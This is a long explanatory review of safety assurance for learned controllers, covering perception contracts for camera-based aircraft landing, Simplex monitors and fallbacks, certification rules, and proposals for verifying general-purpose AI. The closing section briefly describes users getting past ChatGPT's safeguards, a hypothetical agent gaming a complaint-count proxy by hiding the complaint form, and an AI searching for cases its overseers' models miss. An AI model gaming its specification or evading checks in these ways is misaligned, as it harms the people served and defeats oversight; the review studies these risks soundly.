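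Li and colleagues automate the second option:

1. Draw aircraft positions and environmental conditions at random, obtain the camera image for each, and record the network's estimate.
2. Fit a function that gives the typical estimate for each true state. This is the centre of the contract.
3. Fit another function for the radius, so that a chosen share of the recorded estimates lies within that distance of the centre.
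4. Divide the aircraft's states into small boxes. For each box, use linear bound propagation to calculate an upper limit on the rate of change of $V$ for any estimate within the radius.
5. If $V$ might not fall in some box outside the target region, remove some of the environmental conditions and fit the contract again.

The algorithm always keeps one set of nominal conditions, such as normal light and no snow. The conditions that remain when step 4 succeeds form the operating design domain, the range of conditions for which the developers declare the system safe. Developers usually choose this range by judgement. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which presents a dataset for camera-based landing, notes that earlier work on the subject rarely describes the range in detail.

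### The automated landing

The aircraft in the study starts its approach 2.3 km from the touchdown point, at a height of 120 metres, and descends at 3 degrees and 10 metres per second. A neural network finds known points on the runway in the camera image, and a conventional geometric algorithm calculates the aircraft's position from them. Gyroscopes measure its orientation. The Lyapunov function is

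$$V = \tfrac12\|e\|^2 + 5\,\big[(1-\cos\phi_e) + (1-\cos\theta_e) + (1-\cos\psi_e)\big],$$

where $e$ is the position error in metres and the three angles are the errors in roll, pitch and yaw. The target region is $V \le 6.48$. If the orientation is perfect, this allows a position error of 3.6 metres, since $\tfrac12 \times 3.6^2 = 6.48$.

In a rendered simulation, Li and colleagues varied the brightness from 0.2 to 1.2 times the nominal level and the angle of the sun from −6 to 34 degrees. With Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports, they varied the brightness from 0.6 to 1 and the snow level from 0 to 0.4. The algorithm found a contract and an operating design domain for each set of images. The domains have irregular shapes, so separate limits on brightness and sun angle would not describe them well.

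The 2023 study had already analysed the rendered landing, using reachability analysis instead of a Lyapunov function to check that the aircraft stays within a series of shrinking boxes as it descends. The algorithm removed most conditions with a brightness below 0.6 or above 1.15. It also removed an area close to nominal brightness, with the sun at 14 to 23 degrees, because glare made the runway too bright for the network to find the points. At the same sun angles but a brightness of only 0.4 to 0.6, the sun made up for the dim light and the network worked reliably. An engineer who set limits by intuition would probably have got both areas wrong.

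The aircraft stayed inside the boxes in all 30 simulated landings within the domain, but left them in eight of ten landings under conditions the algorithm had removed. When the researchers allowed a wider range of starting positions, the algorithm flagged a combination of positions and lighting as unsafe, and all 30 simulated landings under that combination failed.

Another test of the method used a simulated drone that flies through a series of gates in varying light and fog. The drone met the safety requirement in all 20 runs inside the domain and violated it in 19 of 20 runs outside it. So the domain's boundaries separate good conditions from bad ones fairly well, although 30 successful landings are compatible with a failure rate of up to 10%.

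### What is proved and what is tested

The mathematics proves a conditional statement: if every estimate lies within the contract's radius, the aircraft described by the equations lands correctly. Whether the estimates do lie within the radius is a matter of testing, and the tests permit many exceptions. For the landing in the 2023 study, Li and colleagues aimed for 90% of estimates, with a confidence of 99.9% and an allowance of one percentage point for limited data. By Hoeffding's inequality this takes

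$$\frac{\ln(1/0.001)}{2 \times 0.01^2} \approx 34{,}500$$

samples. They used 40,000, and 92.4% of the estimates were within the radius. For the drone they aimed for only 70%, because its vision system was so sensitive to conditions.

The definition of a contract requires 100%, so the safety theorem does not strictly apply to either system. During the 30 simulated landings, 98.6% of about 30,000 estimates were within the radius, which leaves about 14 misses per landing. One landing went outside the calculated set of reachable positions, though not outside the safety boxes. Isolated misses hardly matter, but a run of them could be dangerous, for example if glare hides the runway for several seconds. An average over all conditions is a poor guide to how often such runs occur.

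Even the 90% figure has a weakness, because the algorithm fits the centre and radius to the same samples that it uses to check them and to decide which conditions to remove. With simple functions and 40,000 samples, the effect is probably small.

### Objections and replies

The percentage also depends on how the researchers choose the samples. If they draw positions evenly from a large region but real aircraft spend most of their time in a small part of it, the figure may be far too high or too low for real landings. Li and colleagues accept that their guarantee makes sense only if the sampling distribution stays the same in use, and they leave detecting such shifts to future work. Their practical response is to sample where the vehicle will go, which for the drone meant along its intended path. In the test flights, 93.6% of the estimates were within the radius. The 98.6% in the simulated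 landings is also reassuring, but those landings used the same renderer as the original samples. Mitra's group is working on certified rendering, which bounds the images themselves and could reduce the reliance on samples.

Another objection is that the equations of motion are too simple. In the 2025 study, the aircraft reaches any commanded speed and turning rate immediately, and the equations leave out wind. Astorga and colleagues' general answer is that a model can be simple if it is also permissive. For example, it can let a car skid by up to a certain amount without representing how wet the road is. The principle is sound, but the landing equations contain no such allowance, so the proof doesn't cover gusts. In *Verification and Validation of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Bansal, Wang and colleagues (2024) instead run a detailed flight simulator of a vertically landing aircraft many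 times and estimate the set of reachable states from the results. This gives a probabilistic guarantee about the simulator, which they accept cannot capture everything in the real world.

A domain defined by brightness and sun angle leaves out a dirty lens, a wet runway or a vehicle parked across the markings. Li and colleagues restrict their 2025 claims to environments that a finite list of parameters can describe, and say that they also analysed fog and rain in the earlier study. A longer list helps, but it requires more samples and cannot include conditions nobody has thought of.

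They also suggest checking the contract during flight. This is difficult because the contract starts from the true state, which the aircraft doesn't know. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Perception Contracts and Applications*, instead use a contract that takes the estimate and returns a set that contains the true value with high probability. They applied it to a quadcopter's vision system so that the controller could allow for the whole set. But this contract is also learned from data, so an unfamiliar condition can make both it and the network wrong.

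### The Boeing and Sierra Nevada trials

In January 2024, Quanta Magazine reported that the aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing these guarantees while landing a drone on an aircraft carrier. Boeing planned to use the method later that year to land an experimental aeroplane. Dragos Margineantu, Boeing's chief technologist for AI, said simulations had shown better alignment with the runway. Neither trial seems to have led to published flight results.

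Sierra Nevada's own plans were more modest than a carrier landing. Smith (2023), *Robust and Resilient Autonomy for Advanced Urban Aerial Mobility*, a presentation by one of the company's engineers, sets out a test plan of simulations, followed by flights of a 25 kg drone in open air and near obstacles. The company wanted to land by camera because an enemy can jam the satellite navigation and detect the radar that its existing systems have used in over a million landings. The presentation describes ship landings as very hard, because waves move the touchdown point up and down by 2.5 metres and roll the deck by 10 degrees. The vertical movement alone would take up more than two thirds of the 3.6-metre tolerance in the landing study. Current systems also have a failure probability below one in ten million, and a contract that holds for 90% of estimates falls far short of establishing so low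 a probability.

The NASA-funded project behind this plan ended with a field test in Nevada in May 2025. Aerospace America reports that an aircraft interrupted a survey flight after a simulated fault and made an emergency landing using its onboard perception. The researchers also demonstrated automatic replanning around a simulated obstacle, with a formal safety guarantee. ACRL, a participating control laboratory at the University of Illinois, reports that representatives of Boeing and Sierra Nevada attended.

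Boeing (2025) described taxiing tests in which a Cessna Caravan steered itself along a runway at a NASA facility, following digital instructions from a nearby trailer. The account does not mention perception contracts. In 2026, Mitra's web page still listed a Boeing project on the safety of learning-enabled control systems, so the collaboration has continued.

*FalconWing* (2025) reports that Mitra's group landed a small fixed-wing aircraft indoors with a camera-based controller. The controller succeeded in eight of ten real attempts, and in all ten when they were repeated in simulation from the same starting states. Both failures came after the controller took over with the aircraft's nose pointing steeply down, while the video signal flickered. A domain defined by light and snow would not have excluded either attempt.

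## Monitors and fallback controllers, and what certification rules require

A component that checked FalconWing's pitch and height before and after the handover to the camera-based controller might have prevented its two failed landings.

In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed a general arrangement called Simplex. An advanced controller, which can contain neural networks that nobody has verified, normally operates the plant. A monitor switches to a fallback controller, which is simple enough for engineers to verify, when an accident might otherwise become unavoidable. Sha's best-known example, the Boeing 777, has no learned parts. It has a sophisticated main flight controller and a secondary one based on the older control laws of the 747.

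A safety filter changes individual commands as little as possible, while a Simplex monitor takes the advanced controller out of the loop. After that switch, the plant performs worse, but engineers know in advance how it will behave.

### Switching while recovery is still possible

Suppose a car drives towards a stationary obstacle at speed $v$, and the fallback controller brakes with deceleration $b$. The car needs $v^2/2b$ metres to stop, but the monitor has to switch earlier than that. It checks the distance only at intervals, and the brakes take time to respond. Let $t$ be the sum of these two delays. In the worst case, the advanced controller accelerates at the car's maximum rate $a$ for all of that time. The monitor can therefore leave it in charge only if the distance $d$ to the obstacle satisfies

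$$d \ge vt + \tfrac12 at^2 + \frac{(v+at)^2}{2b}.$$

The limit is 22.5 metres for a car travelling at 50 km/h, with a check every 0.1 seconds, a brake delay of 0.2 seconds, an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared and a deceleration of 6. The car covers 4.3 metres of this before it starts to brake. If the monitor used only the braking distance of 16 metres, the car could hit the obstacle at 32 km/h. On a wet road with a deceleration of 4, the limit rises to 31.6 metres.

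For other plants, engineers calculate the set of states from which the fallback controller can prevent an accident. The monitor must switch whenever some command from the advanced controller could take the plant out of this set before the next opportunity to switch.

Switching back to the advanced controller needs a stricter condition. As the car brakes, the distance it needs to stop shrinks, so the inequality soon holds again. If the monitor returned control immediately, the advanced controller could accelerate and trigger another switch, and the car would lurch towards the obstacle. Engineers can require an extra margin, such as 5 metres, before switching back.

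The fallback controller also needs a safe state to bring the system to. A car can stop, although stopping in a motorway lane creates a new danger. An aeroplane in flight has to climb or circle instead, and only until its fuel runs out.

### What a monitor can watch

The monitor in this example measures the distance to the unsafe set, so the cause of the advanced controller's mistake doesn't matter. The car brakes at the same point whether a network misclassified a sign or a programmer made an error. But the monitor needs data on the obstacle's position and the tyres' grip.

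Other monitors check for unfamiliar inputs and can give a warning much earlier. If it starts to snow and the training data contain no snow, a car can slow down while it is still far from any obstacle. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) considers a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway from camera images. The network has to work when the aircraft is within 10 metres of the centreline and 15 degrees of the runway's direction, and should reject images taken outside that range.

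An unfamiliar input can be harmless, though, such as a new advertisement beside the road, and an ordinary image of a junction can still lead to a wrong prediction. Valentin also lists feature collapse among the problems to test for. This happens when a network turns an unfamiliar image into almost the same internal values as a familiar one, so a monitor that reads only those values cannot tell the two images apart.

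A third kind of monitor predicts whether the plant will break a rule. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (Beirami and Islam, 2026) tested one on a simulated F-16 whose learned controller sets the throttle. In the hardest test, the airspeed had to stay within 2% of its target for the last five seconds of a one-minute run. The monitor predicted the airspeed 0.6 seconds ahead with a linear formula and allowed for a conformal error bound. If any speed within the bound would break the rule, the monitor chose the throttle setting with the best worst case.

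With the monitor, the aircraft met the rule in 19 of 20 runs, compared with 12 when the learned controller flew alone. That difference is unlikely to be chance. A much simpler shield, which only limited how fast the throttle could change, succeeded in 15 runs, and 20 runs are too few to show that the monitor is better. The conformal bound doesn't guarantee the result either. Its coverage is only 70%, and Beirami and Islam calibrated it under normal conditions, whereas the hardest test changed the aerodynamics and added noise and delays. The monitor also made the aircraft slower to respond. After a change of target under normal conditions, the airspeed took 6.3 seconds to settle with the monitor and 2.3 seconds without it.

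### Missed alarms and false alarms

A monitor can miss a danger or raise a false alarm, and reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. Suppose a monitor checks a car's situation ten times a second and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of safe checks. It will raise about 36 false alarms an hour. If the car gets into real danger once in ten hours, there will be about 360 false alarms for every justified one. A car that braked hard this often would cause rear-end collisions, and its owner would try to turn the monitor off.

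Exact monitors are often too slow because they may have to follow a great many possible futures to decide whether an accident is reachable from the current state. In *Neural predictive monitoring and a comparison of frequentist and Bayesian approaches*, Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues (2021) instead trained small neural networks to predict whether a system could reach an unsafe state within a fixed time. They used six simulated systems, including an artificial pancreas, a cruise controller and a helicopter with 29 state variables. For each system, they sampled at least 20,000 states, labelled them with a simulator or an exact checking tool, and trained a network with three layers of ten neurons on the results.

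The networks were right for 99.68% of new states on average. To catch the remaining errors, the researchers added a rule that rejects doubtful predictions. It uses two conformal measures, one of how clearly the prediction favours a single answer and one of how closely the state resembles the calibration data. The rule rejected about 5% of predictions, and these included 99.5% of the errors. It caught every error for five of the six systems, but missed between one and two errors per 10,000 states for the helicopter.

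Bortolussi and colleagues report missed and false alarms only as a combined total in these results, so uncaught missed alarms for the helicopter affected at most about 0.02% of the tested states. This is a good result for such small networks, but still well short of what a vehicle needs. Even for the five systems with no uncaught errors, a test of 10,000 states cannot rule out an error rate of up to 0.03%. At ten checks a second, that would be one error every six minutes on average, although the errors would come in clusters because successive states are similar.

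When the rule rejects a prediction, the system could run the exact tool, but this took almost a second per state for the cruise controller and over two seconds for a system of water tanks. It could instead switch to the fallback every time, but at a 5% rejection rate it would switch every two seconds on average. Retraining the networks on states that the rule had flagged as doubtful reduced the rejection rate to between 0.5% and 4.5%, depending on the system. All these monitors received the exact state of the plant, and the researchers left sensor noise to future work.

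Mao and colleagues worked on the harder problem of predicting safety from camera images alone, without equations or measured state. They tested their predictors on a simulated racing car, a simulated cart balancing a pole, and a small real car. The task was to predict whether each system would be safe a certain number of frames later. For the racing car, the predictor with the best overall accuracy missed 18% of unsafe outcomes at 60 frames ahead, 27% at 120 and 36% at 180. For the real car, the same design missed between 32% and 42%. Mao and colleagues call these errors false positives because they use "positive" to mean safe. They give no separate rate of false alarms, but a score combining both kinds of error fell from 94.6% to 79.0% for the racing car as the predictions reached further ahead.

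Engineers cannot rely on a monitor that misses a fifth of all dangers. Mao and colleagues conclude that a network should output a probability of staying safe instead of a yes or no, and they use conformal prediction to bound the error in this probability. The bound for the racing car averages 9 percentage points, so if the network gives a group of situations a 95% chance of staying safe, the true average for the group could be 86%. The bound applies only to averages over groups of situations, and it is far too wide to distinguish a risk of one in a hundred from one in a million. The predicted probability could help determine when a car should slow down as a precaution, but an engineer could not base the final safeguard on it.

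### When the monitor fails along with the controller

Mao and colleagues also tested the component that judges whether a single image shows a safe situation. On normal images of the racing car, it missed 0.4% of the unsafe ones. On 500 distorted images, it missed 53%, while a version that adjusted itself to each new image missed 7%. Distorted images are likely to cause controller errors too, so the ordinary version becomes unreliable when it is most needed.

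Let $p$ be the probability that the controller makes a dangerous error, and $m$ the probability that the monitor misses it. If the two fail independently, both fail with probability $pm$. Now suppose that a fraction $\beta$ of the controller's errors have a cause that also disables the monitor, such as glare on a camera they share. The probability becomes

$$\beta p + (1-\beta)\,pm.$$

If the controller fails to react to one pedestrian in 10,000 and the monitor misses one in 1,000, independent failures would coincide once in ten million encounters. With a $\beta$ of 5%, they would coincide about once in 200,000, or 50 times as often. Making the monitor ten times as reliable would hardly change this rate, because shared causes account for almost all of it, so engineers would do better to give the monitor a different sensor.

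Using different software is less effective than one might expect, because separately written programs can fail on the same inputs. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment with 27 versions of one program, which students at two universities had written separately. In a million tests, different versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are harder to handle correctly, and people make similar mistakes on them. Networks trained on the same recordings probably share even more of their errors.

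A protective system can also cause an accident when its input is wrong. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a sensor that measures the wing's angle to the airflow gave incorrect readings, which triggered software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. Each aircraft had two such sensors, but the software used only one at a time.

### Safety layers in service

The best-documented fallback of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), protects human pilots. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, reports that flying a controllable aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Lockheed Martin, in *Life Saving Anti-Collision Software Integrated into First F-35s* (2019), describes the system as using terrain mapping, geolocation and automation. According to Host, in *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS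 into F-35As*, Auto GCAS first prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot does not respond, it steers the aircraft away from the ground and then hands back control.

This is a Simplex arrangement with a person in place of the learned controller. The switching condition is the same whether the pilot has lost consciousness or is looking at a target. The system shares few causes of failure with the pilot, since it relies on a stored map and doesn't need to see the ground. An error in the map or in the aircraft's estimated position could still make it fail. To limit false alarms, the developers ranked doing no harm and not impeding the pilot above avoiding collisions, so the system waits until almost the last moment. Pilots can override it. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows a technician maintaining an F-16's system in March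 2026.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large learned model that detects objects, predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the company's driverless cars. A separate onboard validation layer then checks these paths. The model outputs an explicit list of objects and road features as well as internal values that people can't read, and Waymo gives safety checking as one reason for this design.

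Waymo calls its validation layer separate and rigorous but doesn't explain which inputs it uses, so it is unclear how independent the layer is. The model that generates the paths also produces signals for validating them. If the layer gets its information about pedestrians only from this model, it would approve a path through a pedestrian the model had missed. Fox News reports that a second onboard computer can also bring the car to a safe stop if the first one fails. This protects against hardware failure, but if both computers run the same network, they will make the same mistakes.

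NVIDIA puts two complete driving systems in one car. In a speech transcribed in Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026*, chief executive Jensen Huang concedes that no finite amount of driving would show the learned system to be perfectly safe. A rule-based system with traceable decisions therefore runs beside it. An evaluator lets the learned system drive when confidence is high and otherwise switches to the rule-based one. NVIDIA describes the rule-based functions as deterministic and designed to stay within defined bounds.

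Huang doesn't say how the evaluator measures confidence. This matters because a confidence score from the learned system may be high even when the system is wrong. The rule-based system probably needs neural networks too. In its safety report, NVIDIA describes the older generation of driving software as using several networks for perception. Rules about braking are easy to trace, but they rely on the positions that those networks supply.

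Mobileye has published its rules as formulas. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), its engineers Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua set out Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. A car driving at $v_r$ behind another at $v_f$ must keep a distance of at least

$$v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f},$$

where $\rho$ is its response time and $b_f$ is the hardest braking to expect from the car in front. This is the switching condition from before, minus the distance in which the car in front can stop. If both cars drive at 50 km/h and $\rho$ is half a second, $a$ is 3, $b$ is 4 and $b_f$ is 8 metres per second squared, the distance is 25 metres. A car that gets closer must brake at a rate of at least $b$ once its response time has passed.

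Other rules cover cutting in, right of way and places with limited visibility. The rules are meant to ensure that the automated car never causes a crash, but they cannot prevent every crash, since another driver may break them. Whether they achieve this aim depends on the chosen numbers. If the car in front hits a wall, it stops far more abruptly than any brakes would allow, and a 25-metre gap may be too short. The rules also assume that the car correctly locates all other road users. Mobileye deals with perception separately, by building one system that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Glare affects the cameras but not the radar, so the two systems do not share that cause of failure, though heavy rain can impair both.

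### What accident data can show

Defence Blog reports that in May 2020, Lockheed Martin counted ten pilots and nine F-16s saved by Auto GCAS. This is unusually direct evidence for a safety layer because investigators can reconstruct each case from flight data, though they still have to judge whether the pilot would have recovered without help. The count also leaves out crashes that the system failed to prevent. For the F-35, Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives an official forecast that the system will prevent more than 26 collisions over the fleet's service life.

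Waymo's comparison of its crash rates with those of human drivers is strong evidence about the whole car, but the validation layer is only one part of the car. The cars also have better sensors than people, are never impaired by alcohol and follow speed limits. Every mile in the comparison includes all these advantages, so the crash rates cannot be used to work out how much any one of them contributes.

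To isolate the layer's effect, a company would need to run cars without it, which would be irresponsible on public roads. It could instead record every path that the layer rejects and simulate what would have happened if the car had followed it. This would give a rough estimate, limited by how well the simulator represents other road users. A low number of rejections would be hard to interpret, because the learned model might make few errors or the layer might miss most of them.

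For NVIDIA, the data are even less specific. The Mercedes-Benz CLA, the first car with both driving systems, has a five-star rating from Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme. NVIDIA notes that such ratings combine crash protection with systems that help avoid crashes. It describes the car's software as a driver-assistance system, so a person has to supervise it and can correct its mistakes.

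### What certification rules ask for

Certifiers of conventional software examine its possible execution paths and check that each part meets its requirements. Valentin explains that this fails for neural networks because they contain millions of intermediate calculations with no individual meaning, which makes it hard or impossible to verify that a network has captured a known physical relationship. Regulators and standards bodies have therefore asked for other kinds of evidence.

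**European aviation.** The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a roadmap for AI in 2020 and has since issued guidance in stages. Its 2024 concept paper covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. In it, EASA asks developers to provide quantified bounds on how well a network will perform on new data, and to monitor in operation whether inputs and outputs stay within their specified limits. Pilots and other users must receive explanations suited to their tasks. Developers must also use suitable methods to make the network's behaviour understandable to engineers and investigators. EASA expects that these methods may not explain the behaviour well enough. In that case, it asks for additional measures to reduce the remaining risk, such as independent supervision of the network. EASA put a first set of formal specifications out for consultation in November 2025.

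The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap contains principles and plans, not detailed requirements. The agency proposes to gain experience with low-risk applications first, and it distinguishes networks that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in use. An adaptive controller such as Neural-Fly would therefore be harder to get approved than a fixed one. Existing limits on the probability of catastrophic failure apply whatever technology an aircraft contains.

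SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, have jointly developed a standard called ARP6983/ED-324. Drafts set out a process in which developers specify the conditions in which a learned component must work, show that the data represent those conditions, train the network, and verify its performance before and after installing it on the aircraft's hardware. The drafts cover networks whose training ends before use. The process requires evidence about errors but no account of the network's internal mechanism.

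ASTM F3269, a standard practice first published in 2017 and revised in 2021, comes closest to Simplex. It describes how a monitor and one or more recovery functions can bound the behaviour of a complex function on an aircraft. The monitor, the switch and the recovery functions must meet the level of assurance that the aircraft's safety assessment requires. The complex function need not meet that level, so developers don't have to bound its errors or explain it, but they must show that the monitor switches to a recovery function in time.

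ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends two older road-vehicle standards to AI. As NVIDIA summarises them, ISO 26262 covers faults such as a broken chip, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed, such as a detector missing a pedestrian. Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers derive safety requirements for the learned component, choose measurable targets, and argue from evidence that the component meets them. They must also keep checking this argument against data from cars on the road. The document treats explainability as one property that may support the argument.

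The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to state their accuracy, keep logs, allow human oversight and give users enough information to interpret the output. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust. An amendment has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. The duties will apply directly to safety components in the electricity supply, for example. Cars and aircraft have their own EU safety laws, and the European Commission only has to take the Act's requirements into account when adding rules under those laws.

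| Rule or guidance | Error bounds | Monitoring in use | Explanations for users | Internal mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper | Yes, for new data | Yes | Yes | Partial insight, no full account |
| FAA roadmap | No specific method | No specific method | No specific duty | No |
| ARP6983/ED-324 drafts | Evidence of performance | If the safety assessment needs it | Not the main subject | No |
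| ASTM F3269 | Not for the complex function | Yes, the central requirement | No | No |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Targets set by the developer | Yes | Where the safety argument needs them | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Stated accuracy, no bound | Yes | Yes | No |

None of these documents gives a general figure for how often a monitor may fail, so engineers have to derive it from the target for the whole system. Suppose an aircraft may suffer a catastrophic failure at most once in a billion hours, and its learned controller makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours. The monitor and the fallback together may then fail in at most one of 100,000 such cases, including failures that share a cause with the controller's error. By the $3/n$ rule, showing this through testing alone would take 300,000 independent dangerous situations without a failure.

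## Extending the approach to general-purpose AI

Engineers can write down everything a car's braking monitor needs. The state is a few numbers, such as the car's speed and its distance from an obstacle. The laws of motion give the dynamics, and an accident occurs when the distance reaches zero.

A language model, which generates text in response to text, is harder to treat this way. Its developers know the network's calculation exactly, but any harm happens after the text has left the computer. For example, an answer about which household chemicals are dangerous to mix protects most readers but could help a few poison someone. The relevant state now includes the reader's intentions, no equation gives the reader's next action, and people disagree about how much risk makes an answer harmful. An agent, a model that can also send emails, run code or spend money, is even harder to treat this way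 because its actions affect people and computers that its developers know nothing about.

Measured error bounds don't transfer well to general-purpose AI either. Conformal prediction compares each prediction with a true value, but advice often has no true value to compare it with. It also needs new cases to resemble the calibration data, while people who want to misuse a model search for inputs on which it fails. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) reports that testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release.

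### General definitions of stability and robustness

Control engineers define stability and robustness in general terms and then work out what they mean for each kind of system. Ullrich and colleagues propose doing the same for AI, under the name "data control".

The existing definitions do not carry over directly to AI systems. A stable drone returns to its course after a gust, but an image classifier has no course to return to because it processes each image separately. Some AI researchers therefore use "stability" to mean that a model still works when the data change. Ullrich and colleagues consider this too narrow, since AI systems increasingly have a memory and plan ahead. They distinguish static, non-stationary and dynamic AI systems, and describe stability, robustness and sensitivity as properties that engineers should be able to analyse in any of them. They also point out that a controller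 can influence its surroundings, while most AI systems are merely exposed to theirs, though this is less true of agents.

Shared definitions would help engineers and AI researchers understand each other, but they wouldn't prove that an agent is stable. For that, someone would have to decide which quantity should settle, and at what value. For a drone, the quantity is the distance from its course, but there is no obvious equivalent for an agent that manages a company's correspondence. Ullrich and colleagues leave the details for particular classes of AI to future work.

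### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues try to supply what is missing. They define a Guaranteed Safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee, which comes from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. Each part has a counterpart in vehicle control:

| Part | What it does | In a car | For a general agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes the effects of the system's actions, and how uncertain they are | Equations of motion, with limits on grip and on pedestrians' movements | How people, companies and computers respond to what the agent does |
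| Safety specification | States which effects are acceptable | Stay at least 1 metre from pedestrians | Cause no serious harm |
| Verifier | Proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not | Reachability analysis | A proof about each proposed action, or about the whole agent |

The AI system can remain a black box because, as with a safety filter, the guarantee depends on the check and not on how the network arrived at its proposal.

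The world model must include two kinds of uncertainty. Some quantities have a known probability distribution. For others, nobody can justify a probability (economists call this Knightian uncertainty), and the model should give a set of possibilities instead. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour the second way. The set contains everything a person might do, and the verifier has to show that the system is safe in every case. For a pedestrian, the set could contain every path at up to 3 metres per second. For someone who receives an email from an agent, it would contain nearly everything a person can do with information, and a verifier that allowed for all of it would block most emails.

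The model itself may also be wrong. If the probability of this is at most $\epsilon$ at each step, and the verifier has proved the system safe for $n$ steps, then the system is safe in reality with a probability of at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

Suppose a system takes ten steps a second and $\epsilon$ is one in a million. The guaranteed probability of avoiding an accident is 96.5% for an hour and only 42% for a day. The true probability may be much higher, since most errors in a model do not cause accidents. But a limit of one failure in a billion hours would require an $\epsilon$ of about three in 100 trillion, and it is hard to see how anyone could establish such a small error bound for a model of human behaviour.

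Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read. Ad hoc testing is level 1. They want at least level 8, where the developers know what share of the possible situations they have not yet covered. Level 9 is a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure. Every level is relative to the world model, so a level 10 proof about a bad model can provide less assurance than a level 2 test in the real world.

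The self-driving car example is a version of the Simplex architecture, which engineers already use, with monitors that check the world model's assumptions. The specification is a "rulebook" that ranks rules by priority, and the world model covers a set of traffic scenarios. If the monitors detect during the drive that the model's assumptions no longer hold, a backup system takes over, with a shorter list of rules and weaker assumptions about the surroundings.

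#### Writing the specification

Engineers can often state a rule about a whole car even when they can't state one for its parts. For example, they can easily define a collision, though nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Harmful advice from a chatbot is harder to define, because whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world. Developers could instead require that the model never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs.

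A specification could also use a proxy, something measurable that usually goes along with harm. But a capable system may satisfy the proxy without avoiding the harm. For example, an agent that must keep customer complaints below a limit could make the complaint form hard to find. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this problem and conclude that specifications for systems that plan well may have to be very accurate. They reply fairly that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do, but that statement is still just as hard to write.

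### Provably safe systems

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose building the checks into the equipment an AI would need to do damage. They start from proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof that it meets a specification. Special hardware would check the proof and run the code only if the proof is valid. Similar checks would control drones, robots and laboratory machines, and further rules would govern who may change them.

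Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of terrorists who want to make and spread a virus. The AI that designs molecules would output only designs with a proof of safety, the chips would run only certified programs, and the DNA synthesiser and drones would not start without a proof. However intelligent the attackers' AI is, it cannot prove a false theorem, and checking a proof takes little computation. Tegmark and Omohundro would protect nuclear weapons and biological laboratories first, then AI chips and the factories that make them.

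They also expect that the powerful systems in use will generally not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. Instead, AI would discover useful algorithms and rewrite them as ordinary code with proofs, a step that the approach of Dalrymple and colleagues does not require.

A safety filter on a car protects against that car's mistakes even if no other car has one. The hardware scheme, however, needs a worldwide standard, because one manufacturer that leaves out the check could supply everyone who wants to avoid it. Tegmark and Omohundro accept this and compare the regulation they have in mind to the approval of medicines, with automatic enforcement.

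### Objections to proofs about the physical world

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that neither proposal will give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. One objection is that proofs apply to symbols and not to physical events. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a verification tool to show that its software would not fail because of its own bugs. The proof did not cover the landing itself or the effects of a transistor failure. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for around a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would still leave a failure rate of about 40%.

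Engineers can reply that nobody has a proof about a physical bridge either. They calculate with approximate models, measure the strength of the steel, and add a margin for what the model leaves out. This works well. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later reduced the rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The same combination of a model, a measured error and a margin keeps a drone away from an obstacle.

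Dickson accepts that models give useful estimates but objects that advocates promise certainty. This is partly unfair, since the definition of Guaranteed Safe AI explicitly allows a bound on the probability of harm. The comparison with bridges still has a weakness, because a hostile user, unlike wind, looks for the case that the engineers forgot, and an AI system searching for the most effective plan may do the same. For example, chip designers treat stored bits as independent, which is nearly always accurate, but the Rowhammer attack can flip bits in some memory cells by repeatedly reading their neighbours. If a proof about a program assumes reliable memory, it does not rule out this attack.

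#### Missing models and missing data

Dickson also objects that the most serious threats are too complex to model. Predicting exactly how a new virus affects people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds similarly estimates that such a model would take a thousand years' worth of progress in microbiology.

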